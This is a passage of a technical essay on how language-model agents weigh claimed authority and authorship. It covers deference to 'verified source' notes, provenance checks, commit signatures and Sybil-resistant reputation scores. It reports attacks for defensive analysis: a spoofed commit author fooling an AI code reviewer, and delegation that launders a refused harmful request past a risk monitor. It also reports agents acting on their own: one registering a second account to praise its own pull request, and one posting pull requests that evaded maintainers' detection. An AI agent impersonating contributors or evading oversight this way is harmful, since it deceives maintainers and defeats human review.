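| Equal status | 76% | 78% |
| No status information | 76% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1-nano junior, GPT-3.5-turbo senior | 77% | 74% |

According to Barkett, the models have an implicit sense of which is more capable, and a label can't override it. That would explain why calling the weaker model senior had no effect. If the models recognised each other's ability, though, the weaker one should have deferred more when their status was equal, but the difference was only 2 points.

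A simpler reading is that the labels had no effect on GPT-3.5-turbo, while GPT-4.1-nano deferred less when the prompt called it senior. Both models may have deferred more in mixed pairs because a model can only move towards its partner if their first ratings differ, and two copies of one model will often give the same rating.

The exact numbers don't deserve much weight, because the thesis gives 50 trials per condition in its methods and about 500 in its results, and both models are small and old. The effect of the senior label on GPT-4.1-nano is still large enough to worry about. The label halved the rate at which the model moved towards a second opinion, although nothing in the label made the model's ratings more accurate.

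### Believing a "verified source"

The evidence on claims is newer and the effects are larger. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions, then asked them again with an added note that read "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by a wrong answer. They counted how many answers changed from correct to the wrong answer given in the note.

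| Model | Wrong without the endorsement | Correct answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 9% | 88% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 53% | 83% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 23% | 65% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 10% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 45% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3% | 1% |

In all five open models, a note that hedged its suggestion of a wrong answer flipped the fewest answers, and one that attributed the same wrong answer to a "verified source" flipped the most, so the models weren't just repeating whatever answer the prompt mentioned.

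Flipping is not always a mistake. Suppose a model is right with probability *m*, the source is right with probability *s*, and they make errors independently. When they disagree, the odds that the source is right and the model wrong, rather than the reverse, are

*s*(1 − *m*) / *m*(1 − *s*)

These odds are greater than 1 exactly when *s* is greater than *m*, so a model should switch if the source is more reliable than it is. OLMo-3.1 gets more than half the questions wrong, so switching to the answer of almost any decent source is a sensible policy for it, even though it will lose some correct answers. GPT-5.4 gets about 92% right and should switch only if sources that appear as "verified" are right more often than that.

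The models don't seem to apply this rule. Grok-4.20 flipped almost twice as often as GPT-5.4, although their accuracy is nearly the same. Anyone can type the word "verified" in a public thread, so it is evidence only if the harness supplies it.

Kumar and Chopra compared this note with a message in which the user said "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is", again followed by the wrong answer. For GPT-5.4, the note raised the rate of wrong answers by 35 percentage points, while the user's claim lowered it by 3. For Grok-4.20, the note raised the rate by 80 points and the user's claim raised it by 1. GPT-OSS and Gemma-4 showed the same pattern less strongly. In Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3.1, the user's claim had at least three quarters as much effect as the note.

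Developers have worked for years to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user regardless of the facts. In this test, GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 resisted the user well but gave way to a line that mentioned a source. A low sycophancy score is therefore no reason to expect an agent to question the famous engineer's comment.

### Separating the source from the user

The difference between source and user also shows up inside some of the models. Kumar and Chopra subtracted a model's average activations on neutral prompts from its average activations on prompts with the wrong source note. The result, which they call the source direction, is a list of numbers that describes how the note shifts the model's internal state. They computed a user direction the same way from prompts with the user's claim.

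They could then remove a direction while the model was working. If *h* is the model's activation at some layer and *v* is the direction, scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*) *v*

The term (*h* · *v*) measures how far the activation points along *v*, and the subtraction takes that part away and leaves everything else unchanged. If one general habit of deference lay behind both effects, removing either direction should reduce agreement with sources and users alike. The changes, in percentage points, were:

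| Model | Direction removed | Agreement with a wrong source | Agreement with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

The user and source directions are clearly separate in Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, but in OLMo-3.1 the separation holds only one way. Removing OLMo-3.1's user direction left agreement with sources unchanged, while removing its source direction reduced agreement with users slightly more than removing the user direction did.

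The two directions are also nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. Kumar and Chopra suggest that both mostly encode that somebody has endorsed an answer, and only to a small extent who. Their result from another task fits this idea. They fitted a similar direction from prompts with correct and incorrect source notes, then added it to GPT-OSS during conversations in which a user kept repeating a false premise. This raised the share of conversations in which the model eventually gave in from 39% to 91%, even though no source was involved.

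In a further experiment targeting the remainder, Kumar and Chopra attributed the same claim to either a verified expert source or the user, then shifted the model's activations from the source pattern towards the user pattern without changing the prompt. This closed 55% to 61% of the gap between agreement with the source and agreement with the user in the three models from the table. So these models represent who made a claim at least partly separately from the claim itself, and that representation affects their answers.

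Three of the eight models don't fit this account. OLMo-2 reacted about equally to sources and users, and removing a direction for its general assistant persona reduced agreement with sources by 70 points, about as much as removing the source direction. Its deference to sources may therefore be part of that persona. Gemma-4 flipped 63% of its correct answers, but the direction that Kumar and Chopra fitted for it tracked the endorsement without reliably controlling the answer. Gemini-3.1-Pro resisted both the source and the user. Kumar and Chopra could extract an answer from only 77% of its replies, compared with over 90% for every other model, but its behaviour differed so much from the other models' that the result probably isn't an artefact.

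Removing a direction for authority in general also shows promise as a remedy. It cut the rate at which Qwen3.5 gave the endorsed wrong answer from 43% to 5%, with no detectable loss on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. GPT-OSS improved less, from 60% to 44%. But Kumar and Chopra didn't test whether the edited models still benefit from a source that is right. An agent in the date thread needs to learn from both the regular contributor and the new account, so an edit that made it ignore everyone would be no improvement.

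### Choosing between identical articles

An agent often has to choose between sources before it believes or obeys any of them, for example when it picks which search results to open. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, showed twelve models two news stories with the same meaning but different publishers' names, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. They did the same with research papers and online shops, and controlled for the order of the two items. This is a simple author swap test, which compares what a model does with the same text under different author labels.

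Most of the larger models had strong preferences and tended to favor the same sources. The smallest models chose more evenly. A preference between two identical stories does no harm in itself, since the model has to pick one and the source's name is the only difference. It matters more whether the preference follows relevant evidence and whether it persists when the stories differ.

The models were fairly good at judging whether a source was relevant to the topic. When recommending reading for a seminar, they chose papers from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the topic was health and 19% of the time if it was computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy in 97% of electronics comparisons and 51% of grocery comparisons. These preferences varied by topic as they would if they were based on each source's track record, even though no one showed the models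 one. However, for papers on computational linguistics, the models ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist conference on machine translation.

The models were worse at interpreting explicit credentials. Khan and colleagues replaced the names of sources with facts about them. For research venues, they used the h5-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* papers from the past five years have at least *h* citations each. The models consistently preferred higher values.

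Some models favoured sources with more followers, while others favoured sources with fewer. GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to prefer fewer followers when asked directly about credentials, but gave more weight to higher counts when choosing between articles. Models also reacted differently to a source's age in years than to its founding date, although both give the same information. If a harness puts the famous engineer's follower count in an author label, we therefore can't predict whether the agent will give the engineer's instructions more weight or less.

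The form of a name also mattered. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% of the time under its handle on the social network X. In most other cases, names that looked alike got similar treatment, which is convenient for readers but also helps impostors.

Khan and colleagues then used real articles, which differed in content. AllSides, a news aggregator, collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same events. For each of 3,855 events, a model received one article of each kind and chose one. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the publishers' names, the models' choices depended largely on the name rather than the content, and they chose right-leaning articles more often under a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name.

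An instruction not to favour any source made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference. But instructions did work in another task, choosing between sellers on Amazon. When asked to focus on price, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48%. When asked to focus on delivery, it chose the fastest offer 69% of the time, up from 54%.

Khan and colleagues don't know where the preferences come from. They checked whether models favour outlets whose names often appear near the phrase "journalistic standards" in training text, and found that this doesn't explain the rankings. Fox News appears near the phrase more often than CNN and the BBC do, yet it ranks low and they rank high. The twelve models they tested are mostly small and none is recent, so the rankings may not carry over to newer models.

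### Why the studies disagree

Barkett's pilot suggests that credentials hardly matter, while Kumar and Chopra found that one line about a source can overturn most of a model's correct answers. The results differ partly because "verified" describes the answer itself, whereas a PhD describes a person, and the model must still infer what that implies about a film review. The closest match to the pilot's credentials is a user's claim to be a domain expert, which also had little effect on GPT-5.4 or Grok-4.20.

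The tasks also differ, because Barkett's models could reread the film review, while the trivia models could check the note only against their memory. Fixing the date bug is more like the film review task, since the agent can read the code and run the tests. But neither study let a model check anything with tools, so it is a guess that an agent that can test a claim will rely less on the name attached to it.

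The two prompts that changed models' behavior gave them something definite to use. A statement about precedence changed how the models in Barkett's study behaved, and a focus on price changed how those in Khan and colleagues' study shopped. A request to be unbiased, which offered no replacement for what the model was meant to disregard, had almost no effect. If this pattern holds, "prefer the fix that passes the most tests" should work better in a project's instructions than "ignore who wrote the comment". Removing the names before the text reaches the model would be more reliable than either, where the project can do without them.

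The disagreement over model size is the hardest to resolve. Khan and colleagues found stronger preferences in larger models, which might suggest that the most capable models defer the most, but Gemini-3.1-Pro barely reacted to the source. The studies measured different outcomes, which may explain some of this. A model that knows the answer to a trivia question well has a reason to resist the source's influence. It has no such reason when choosing between two identical news stories, and a larger model knows more about the publishers. By the same logic, fame would influence the agent in the date thread most when it chooses between two plausible fixes, and least once a test has shown that one of them fails.

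## Establishing who wrote a text

An author label is only useful if the harness bases it on something the writer couldn't fake.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of provenance. Claimed provenance is what a text states about its own origin, such as "owner here, please merge this". Role-based provenance is the text's position in the model's input, such as a user message or tool output. Authenticated provenance is an origin established by a check outside the text.

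Claims inside the text can't settle authorship, however carefully a model reads them. Let *Q*₁ be the probability distribution of the texts that the owner would write and *Q*₀ the distribution of an impostor's texts. The total variation distance between them, TV, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If both origins are equally likely beforehand, even the best possible reader is wrong with probability

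*P* = (1 − TV(*Q*₁, *Q*₀)) / 2

If an impostor imitates the owner perfectly, the total variation distance (TV) between their texts is 0, and the reader can only guess which of them wrote a text. Any extra weight the model gives the owner then goes to the impostor too. Kawada and Kellis point out that a code computed with a secret key raises TV to almost 1, as long as software outside the conversation checks the code.

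The harness also has to use labels that writers can't forge. If it marks the owner's comments by putting "[owner]" in front of them, a stranger can type "[owner]" in front of their own.

### What each kind of evidence proves

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Name typed in the text | The writer knew the name | Whether that person was involved at all |
| Platform login | Someone or something had access to the account | Who was using it, and whether they wrote the words |
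| Project role | The project gave this account certain permissions | Whether the right person still controls the account |
| Commit author field | What somebody entered in Git, the program that records changes | Whether the named author knows about the change |
| Cryptographic signature | A holder of the key signed exactly this content | Who holds the key, and who wrote the content |
| Agent credential | Which program is acting, and sometimes for whom | What the program read first, and whether it is right |

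For comments in the date thread, the login and the project role are the best evidence available. GitHub supplies both, and commenters can't change either through what they write. But a login doesn't show who is using the account. WorkOS's *OAuth's On-Behalf-Of flow for AI agents* (2026) explains that the audit log looks the same whether the user, a script, an agent or a thief acted.

Loosemore (2026) writes in *Know Your Agent* that some agents sign their network traffic, while others work inside a person's ordinary browser session, where a service may be unable to tell them from the customer. Open source projects have already faced this problem. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes an autonomous agent that opened an account as "Kai Gritun" in February 2026 and sent 103 pull requests to 95 repositories within two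 weeks. Maintainers merged several of them.

Not knowing who is behind an account is often acceptable. Flanagan (2026) argues in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that a service can establish an agent's authority to do something without learning who granted it, and warns that extra identifying information could let companies track people across services. For the date library, the harness likewise has to establish that the owner's account has administrative control, but it doesn't need the owner's legal name.

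### Commits and signatures

A commit, which is a recorded set of changes to a project's files, has its own author field, but this field is much weaker evidence than a login. GitHub's *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits* explains that people working on their own computers can set both the author and the committer (whoever recorded the change) to whatever they like. GitHub then matches the email address to an account, so a stranger's commit can appear beside the famous engineer's name and picture. SC Media's *AI code reviewer fooled by spoofed developer identity* describes a demonstration in which a reviewer built on Claude accepted malicious code because the author field named a trusted developer.

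Maintainers regularly pass on other people's work, so projects can't reject every commit whose author differs from the account that uploaded it. Vanderbilt University's *Who's Pushing the Code?* (2025), a study of 12.5 million commits, found that this makes impersonation hard to detect, because GitHub treats it like normal collaboration. A harness should at least base its author label on the account that opened the pull request, and show the commit's author field separately as an unverified claim.

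A signature is better. The signer's software combines the commit with a private key to produce a code, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the code fits both the key and the content. Changing one character of the commit breaks the match. But GitHub's *About commit signature verification* shows how much a green "Verified" badge leaves out:

- The signature belongs to the committer. If the author is someone else and has switched on a stricter setting called vigilant mode, GitHub shows "Partially verified", because the author may not have consented.
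- GitHub itself signs commits that people make on its website. These badges prove a login, not possession of a personal key.
- A commit stays verified after its signer revokes the key or leaves the organisation.
- One way of accepting a pull request, "Rebase and Merge", creates new commits without a verified signature, so honest work can lose its badge.

By default, unsigned commits have no badge. Since few developers sign their work, a missing signature is weak evidence of anything. These signatures also cover only commits and tags (named versions of the code), so they could help confirm who recorded the regular contributor's six-line fix, but not who wrote any of the five comments.

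### Credentials for agents

The last comment in the date thread comes from another agent, and it isn't obvious what identifying that agent would mean. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four levels. The model is the trained network, which thousands of unrelated agents may share. The agent is a particular setup of that model, with its own instructions and tools, which its operator can change. The workload is one running copy. Delegated identity records what a person or organisation has authorised it to do.

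The credentials for running copies are the most mature. They can prove that a trusted process is making a request, but as Otsuka and colleagues note, they authenticate the container and not the content. If the other agent had one, the harness could reliably identify which process called the bug a duplicate, but the credential would be no evidence that the bug is one. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a separate record for reliability.

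Delegation is harder. Each time one agent passes work to another, the permissions should shrink or stay the same. Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth, the usual system for letting one program act for a user, handles a single handover well but has no adequate way to verify a longer chain. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a proposal that includes a formal argument that a single unverifiable agent undermines verification for every agent after it.

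Standards for agent identity are still being developed. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force adopted a draft called *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* and has since replaced it. Under that draft, according to Tech Stackups, an agent signs in as itself and carries its user's identity as a separate claim. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the US standards agency NIST published a concept paper in February 2026 and received more than 600 formal responses, but NIST has no finished guidance yet. A survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues found that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys, which make one agent look like another.

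### Following one comment

Even a perfect check of the account only establishes who posted a text. Suppose the new account in the date thread writes: "Files from the old program still give the wrong date. Run the attached script to see it." Other people and agents then reuse the comment:

| What happens | Apparent author | What the harness should keep |
|---|---|---|
| The new account posts it | New account | Comment ID, login, project role and time |
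| The regular contributor quotes it in a reply | Regular contributor | A link from the quoted words to the original comment |
| An agent summarises the thread | The summarising agent | The comment IDs behind each claim |
| The harness saves the summary to a memory file | The project, or the agent itself | The same IDs, and the lowest permission among the authors |
| The agent passes the task to a second agent | The user | The same record, with the text marked as quoted material |

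Authorship is first obscured when a contributor's reply quotes a newcomer's request to run a script. GitHub records one author for the whole reply, so the request is now labeled "Contributor". The quote marks don't help much, because they are ordinary characters that the contributor typed, and the contributor could have altered or invented the quoted words. A harness can compare the quotation with earlier comments and, if they match, restore the link to the original author.

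The summary is a bigger problem. An agent might write "several people report that old files still fail; run the script to confirm", which presents one report and a repetition of it as two independent reports and omits both people's names.

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) measured how much information about sources such summaries lose. It used 100 scenarios about invented facts, in which every web page repeated a claim from the same weak source. GPT-4o recognised the weak sourcing in 97 cases when asked directly. When it wrote a summary and then answered from the summary alone, 76 of the 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own verdict to the summary as a separate field cut this to 3.

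A fixed English sentence worked as well as a data field for the verdict, as long as the summary couldn't reword it. But a wrong verdict survives summarization just as well as a correct one. When Jiao and colleagues used a weaker model to judge the sources, the models that received a wrong verdict repeated the mistake in 159 of 164 cases. GPT-4o is an old model, and some newer ones judge sources much better when they can see the pages, but no model can recover an author whom the summary never mentioned.

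Working out who wrote a text afterwards is also unreliable. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) asked a model which lines of a document supported its answer, and roughly half of the references failed verification. *LMLineage* (2026) found that standard text matching fails once a model paraphrases the source. The harness therefore has to record the source when it copies or summarises the text.

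### Authority from where a text sits

In the last two steps of the table, the comment is no longer attributed to its author, and it also gains authority. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces this to how a harness builds the model's input, which it does anew for each call. If the harness puts text from a web page or comment into a user message, the model cannot distinguish it from text the user wrote.

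For a piece of text *c*, they write *P*(*c*) for its level in the instruction hierarchy when it first reached the agent and *P*ₕ(*c*) for the level at which the harness presents it later. Text has gained authority whenever

*P*ₕ(*c*) > *P*(*c*)

An agent can receive a user message that the user did not send when another agent delegates a task, the harness repeats a stored goal, or a scheduled task starts. In one comparison, GPT-5.5 refused a harmful request that it had read in a file. When the main agent passed the same request to a second agent running on the same model, it arrived as a user message and the second agent carried it out. A separate model that reviews risky actions rated the action as high risk but approved it on the grounds that the user had asked for it.

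Both models followed the instruction hierarchy and obeyed the role tags correctly, but the tags were wrong. Training models to obey role tags better therefore wouldn't fix the problem, and might make it worse.

A file's name also affects how much authority its text has. He et al. found that an ordinary README arrives as tool output, while AGENTS.md arrives at user level in OpenAI's Codex and at system level in two other harnesses, Kimi and OpenCode. So the same sentence can gain or lose authority when a developer switches tools.

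Comparing *P*ₕ(*c*) with *P*(*c*) wouldn't catch everything, because *P*(*c*) describes how text entered the agent, not who wrote it. If a newcomer's pull request adds a line to AGENTS.md and a tired maintainer merges it, the line starts at a high level. That level may be justified, since the merge counts as an endorsement, but the harness should still be able to show who proposed the line and who accepted it. Git's history can help with this.

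### Keeping the label

A simple rule prevents text from gaining authority by accident. If an agent produces a text *d* from sources *c*₁ to *cₙ*, and *L* is the level of permission attached to each, then

*L*(*d*) = min { *L*(*c*₁), …, *L*(*cₙ*) }

Computer security has used versions of this rule since Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). A summary of all five comments in the date thread would have no permission to direct anything, wherever the harness stored it. Only someone with permission could raise its permission level.

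The drawback is that the owner's decision about function names is also ranked lowest when it is summarised together with a stranger's comment. Labelling each claim separately avoids this, but the summarising agent must match claims to sources correctly. Jiao and colleagues tested only handovers with a single claim, so it is unclear how well separate labelling works for a long thread.

Permission is only a rough guide to reliability, so the harness should keep the list of authors too. The memory file could then read: "Reported by an account opened this week; quoted by a regular contributor; nobody has confirmed it." An agent reading this can tell it has only one report.

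### Edits, bots and stolen accounts

A comment can change after someone endorses it. Maintainers who use the system from GitHub Next can endorse a comment with a thumbs-up, which stays on the comment even if the commenter later edits it. People with write access can also edit other people's comments, which leaves the original author's name above someone else's words.

The remedy is to store a hash of the approved text (a short code computed from its exact content) and drop the approval if the hash changes. Git already identifies each commit by a hash, so approving a specific commit is safer than approving a branch, which may change. The endorser should also be a different party from the author, and two account names don't guarantee that. WorkOS describes a test in which an agent registered a second account to praise its own pull request.

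Quotation is also a problem with automated accounts. GitHub Next gives trusted bots the same level as the project's members, and its built-in list includes Dependabot, which proposes updates to the outside packages a project uses. Dependabot's pull requests often include release notes that strangers wrote for those packages. Even though the bot is genuine, a label based on its account would treat the notes as a member's words. A harness should trust the bot's own statements, such as which version it proposes, and label the notes as quoted text.

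A stolen account passes nearly every check in this section. GitHub Next acknowledges that its system will mark comments as approved if an attacker posts them from a maintainer's account. The attacker can also produce verified commits without the maintainer's private key by editing files on GitHub's website. Authentication cannot detect a genuine maintainer who is hostile, as in the xz case, where a trusted contributor planted a backdoor in a widely used compression tool.

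Limiting what an agent can do helps when identity checks fail. Loosemore recommends asking the person again before doing anything unusual or irreversible, and keeping a way to undo actions. The agent has to ask through a different channel, since a thief who controls the account would answer yes. Good records also make it easier to clean up afterward. Once the owner knows when the account was stolen, a harness that has kept comment IDs and times can find every summary and memory file that drew on the thief's comments and remove what came from them.

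## Scoring authors and resisting false accounts

Once a harness can identify which account wrote which text, it can record how each account's contributions turned out. An agent can't reread years of history every time it opens a thread, so the harness usually has to condense the record into a score. The scoring rule determines a newcomer's starting score, how quickly good contributions raise it, and how hard it is to fake a good history.

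### Turning a record into a score

One simple rule comes from online trade. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, count an account's good and bad outcomes and compute

*score* = (*good* + 1) / (*good* + *bad* + 2)

The formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every account's record, so an account with no outcomes yet scores 0.5. Eight good outcomes and two bad ones give 9/12 = 0.75, slightly below the raw success rate of 80%. The imaginary outcomes matter less as real ones accumulate, so 80 good outcomes and 20 bad ones give 0.79.

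The scoring rule follows from Bayes' rule if every success rate between 0 and 1 is assumed equally likely for an unknown account. After some outcomes, the possible rates follow a beta distribution, and the score is its mean. The mean doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. An account with no record and an account with 50 good and 50 bad outcomes both score 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.29 for the first and 0.05 for the second. A harness should therefore pass on the counts along with the score.

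The starting value of 0.5 is also an assumption, and it is too high if only 10% of newcomers' bug reports are right. Maintainers who know this figure can replace the imaginary success and failure with 0.2 of a success and 1.8 of a failure, so that an empty record scores 0.1. One good outcome then raises a newcomer to 0.40 instead of 0.67. A high starting value also rewards people for abandoning bad records, because anyone whose score has fallen below it gains by opening a new account. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick named this problem "cheap pseudonyms".

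A score of 0.75 also doesn't measure how hard the work was. Suppose the regular contributor in the date thread earned eight successes by correcting typos and had two failures in the date code. Jøsang and Ismail let each outcome have its own weight, such as the value of a sale. If correcting a typo counts a tenth as much as a code fix, the contributor's score drops to 1.8/4.8 = 0.38. A separate score for date code alone would be 0.25. This score is the relevant one for judging the contributor's six-line fix, although it rests on only two outcomes.

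The age of the outcomes also matters, since people improve, lose interest or sell their accounts. Jøsang and Ismail multiply each outcome's weight by a forgetting factor λ every time a newer one arrives. With λ = 0.8, an account scores 0.80 if its two failures came first and 0.57 if they came last. But because this method discounts by the number of newer outcomes rather than by time, someone could shrink a serious failure's weight to about a tenth by making ten quick typo fixes.

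Finally, the score hides who did the rating. Suppose a rater has a record of *g* good and *b* bad outcomes and reports *G* good and *B* bad outcomes for somebody else. Jøsang and Ismail discount the report so that its good outcomes count as only

2*gG* / ((*b* + 2)(*G* + *B* + 2) + 2*g*)

and its bad outcomes shrink in the same proportion. If a rater with eight good outcomes and two bad ones reports eight good and two bad, the report counts as 2 good and 0.5 bad. A rater with no record has *g* = 0, so the report counts for nothing. This stops brand-new accounts from praising each other into existence, at least until somebody with a record has rated one of them.

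No formula defines a good outcome. For code, whether a pull request was merged is an obvious but imperfect measure, because maintainers sometimes reject good changes that don't fit their plans and merge bad ones when they are tired. A better measure is whether the merged change is still in place six months later, though this delays the result.

### Scores built from endorsements

A project has no past outcomes by which to score someone who has never worked on it, such as the famous engineer. It can use other people's opinions of that person instead, if it has some way of deciding whose opinions count.

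EigenTrust weights each user's opinions by how much other users trust that user. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it for file-sharing networks, where strangers were handing out fake and infected files. Each user *i* scores user *j* by subtracting the number of bad downloads from the number of good ones, with negative results counted as zero. User *i* then divides this score by the total of *i*'s scores for all users, which gives *c*ᵢⱼ, the share of *i*'s trust that goes to *j*. Without this division, a hostile account could give its friends arbitrarily high ratings.

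The algorithm then repeats a single update until the scores stop changing:

*t*⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = (1 − *a*) *C*ᵀ*t*⁽ᵏ⁾ + *a p*

Here *t* lists every account's score, with the scores adding up to 1, *C* is the table of trust shares, and *p* divides a total of 1 among a few pre-trusted accounts, such as those of the network's designers. In each round, every account passes a fraction 1 − *a* of its score to the accounts it endorses, and the remaining fraction *a* goes back to the pre-trusted accounts. In a simulation with 1,000 users, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds. Google's PageRank scores web pages in much the same way, with links as endorsements.

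Kamvar and colleagues found that EigenTrust reduced bad downloads in simulations even when 70% of users colluded against it. They also acknowledge that the division loses information, since a share of zero can mean a bad experience or none, and two users with equal shares may be equally excellent or equally mediocre. The method also assumes that people who supply good files judge others honestly, which is less obvious for software, where a good programmer may endorse people carelessly.

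Advogato, a community website for free software developers that launched in 1999, used a different method to decide who could post articles and comments. Members certified each other as Apprentice, Journeyer or Master, according to *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* by the site's founder (Levien, 2004). The software treated trust as a liquid that flows along these certifications from a fixed starting group, the seed. Each account had a limited capacity, which shrank with its distance from the seed. An accepted account used one unit of the flow and could pass on at most the rest of its capacity. The software stopped accepting accounts when the flow ran out.

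The limited capacity bounds the damage from a mistake. If *X* is the set of honest accounts that have certified a false one, and *c*ₓ is the capacity of account *x*, then the number of false accounts accepted is at most

Σ (*c*ₓ − 1), summed over all *x* in *X*

*A comparison of two trust metrics* (Ruderman, 2004) gives the capacities on the live site as 800 for the seed, 200 for accounts one or two steps away and 50 for accounts three steps away. One fooled account next to the seed could therefore let in up to 199 false ones. That is a lot, but the limit doesn't grow with the number of accounts the attacker creates.

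Levien reports very little spam on the site and calls this anecdotal evidence. The certifications were the weak point. Ruderman describes a fake account, "rms", set up in the name of Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement. 288 members certified it as a Master, which put it in fourth place on the site. One of them openly doubted that the account was real but certified it anyway, because Stallman deserved the honour. The members were rewarding fame, and the software counted their certifications as evidence of skill and trustworthiness.

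### A ring of false accounts

A small example shows how the methods respond to an attack. The owner endorses two contributors, A and B, who both endorse the owner. An attacker opens accounts F1, F2 and F3, which endorse each other in a circle. Later F1 does A a favour, and A endorses F1 as well as the owner.

In the EigenTrust rows of the table, everyone splits their trust equally among the accounts they endorse. In the version with pre-trust, *a* = 0.2 and the owner is the only pre-trusted account. The version without pre-trust sets *a* = 0 and starts everyone with equal scores. In Advogato's method, the owner has a capacity of 5, accounts one step away have 3, those two steps away have 2, and all others have 1.

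| Method | Three false accounts, no outside endorsement | Three false accounts, endorsed by A | 300 false accounts, endorsed by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta score, one good outcome per endorsement | 0.67 each, the same as A and B | 0.67 to 0.75 each | 0.67 to 0.75 each |
| EigenTrust without pre-trust | 50% of all trust | All of it | All of it |
| EigenTrust with pre-trust | None | 31% of all trust | 31% of all trust |
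| Advogato's method | None accepted | Two accepted | Two accepted |

The beta score fails because it counts every endorsement equally. The false accounts could each raise their score to about 0.99 by endorsing each other another hundred times. EigenTrust without pre-trust does even worse once A makes a mistake, because trust flows into the ring and never leaves.

With pre-trust, a fifth of the ring's trust returns to the owner in every round. If *R* is the ring's total and *e* is the trust that A sends to F1, the scores settle where *R* = 0.8(*e* + *R*), so *R* = 4*e*, regardless of how many accounts are in the ring. A scores 0.154 and sends half of that to F1, so *e* = 0.077 and *R* = 0.31. Levien calls this the bottleneck property, which means that a bad account's own endorsements should not significantly change how much trust crosses the link leading to it.

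Setting *a* to 0.5 would cut the ring's share to 8%, but the scores would reflect little beyond the owner's opinions. In general, if the starting group contains no false accounts, the false accounts' total score is at most (1/*a* − 1) times what the fooled accounts scored before the attack. Ruderman proved this bound for PageRank, and it also holds for EigenTrust.

Advogato's bound holds too, but Ruderman found a flaw in how people read it. Capacity depends on distance from the seed, and an attacker can change that distance. In one example, the attacker fools one account of capacity 400 and another 400 accounts of capacity 1. If fooling an account takes effort equal to its capacity, the attack takes 800 units of effort. One of the attacker's own accounts then certifies the 400 capacity-1 accounts, which moves them closer to the seed and raises their capacity to 25. The attacker can then get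 up to 400 × 24 + 399 = 9,999 false accounts accepted. In the comments on Ruderman's post *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, Matt Brubeck objected that an attacker may be able to get honest accounts to certify only false accounts, not each other. Ruderman replied that the attacker can route the certifications through a false account with no more than four times the effort, and Brubeck agreed.

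Simple vouching rules don't set even a flawed limit on the number of false accounts. If a project accepts anyone whom two accepted accounts vouch for, an attacker who gets two false accounts accepted can use them to admit any number of others. Vouch, a tool that open source projects use to record whom they trust, also relies on one person vouching for another, so the reach of a single endorsement matters there too.

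### Why somebody has to choose whom to trust first

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that software can't find the honest accounts from the pattern of endorsements alone. They call a scoring rule symmetric if it uses only that pattern and renaming the accounts wouldn't change the scores. A rule is Sybil-proof if nobody can gain by adding false accounts, and no useful symmetric rule meets that standard.

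In the proof, the attacker creates a false twin of every account in the network and copies all the endorsements among the originals. The two halves then have the same pattern of endorsements, so a symmetric rule must give the most trusted person's twin the same score as that person. More data or a cleverer formula can't help, because the two halves don't differ in anything the rule is allowed to use.

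Choosing which accounts to trust at the start breaks the tie. In an open source project, the owner is the natural person to choose them, since the owner already has permission to decide who may do what. The scores are then the owner's opinion, extended through other people's endorsements, and a harness should describe them that way. A project with different pre-trusted accounts could reasonably reach different scores from the same endorsements.

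But even with a trusted starting point, an attacker can use a false account to overtake honest people. In the small network above, suppose the attacker has only F1, which endorses nobody. EigenTrust treats such an account as trusting the pre-trusted accounts, and F1 scores 0.08. If the attacker adds one false partner and the two endorse each other, F1 rises to 0.17, above the two real contributors, who each score 0.15. The pre-trusted owner does limit how much the ring can gain in total.

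Maximum flow does better here. It scores each account by the most trust that could flow to it from the starting point if each link had a limited capacity and no other account drew on it. F1's score can't exceed the capacity of the link from A, however many partners F1 has. Cheng and Friedman showed that some rules of this kind are Sybil-proof.

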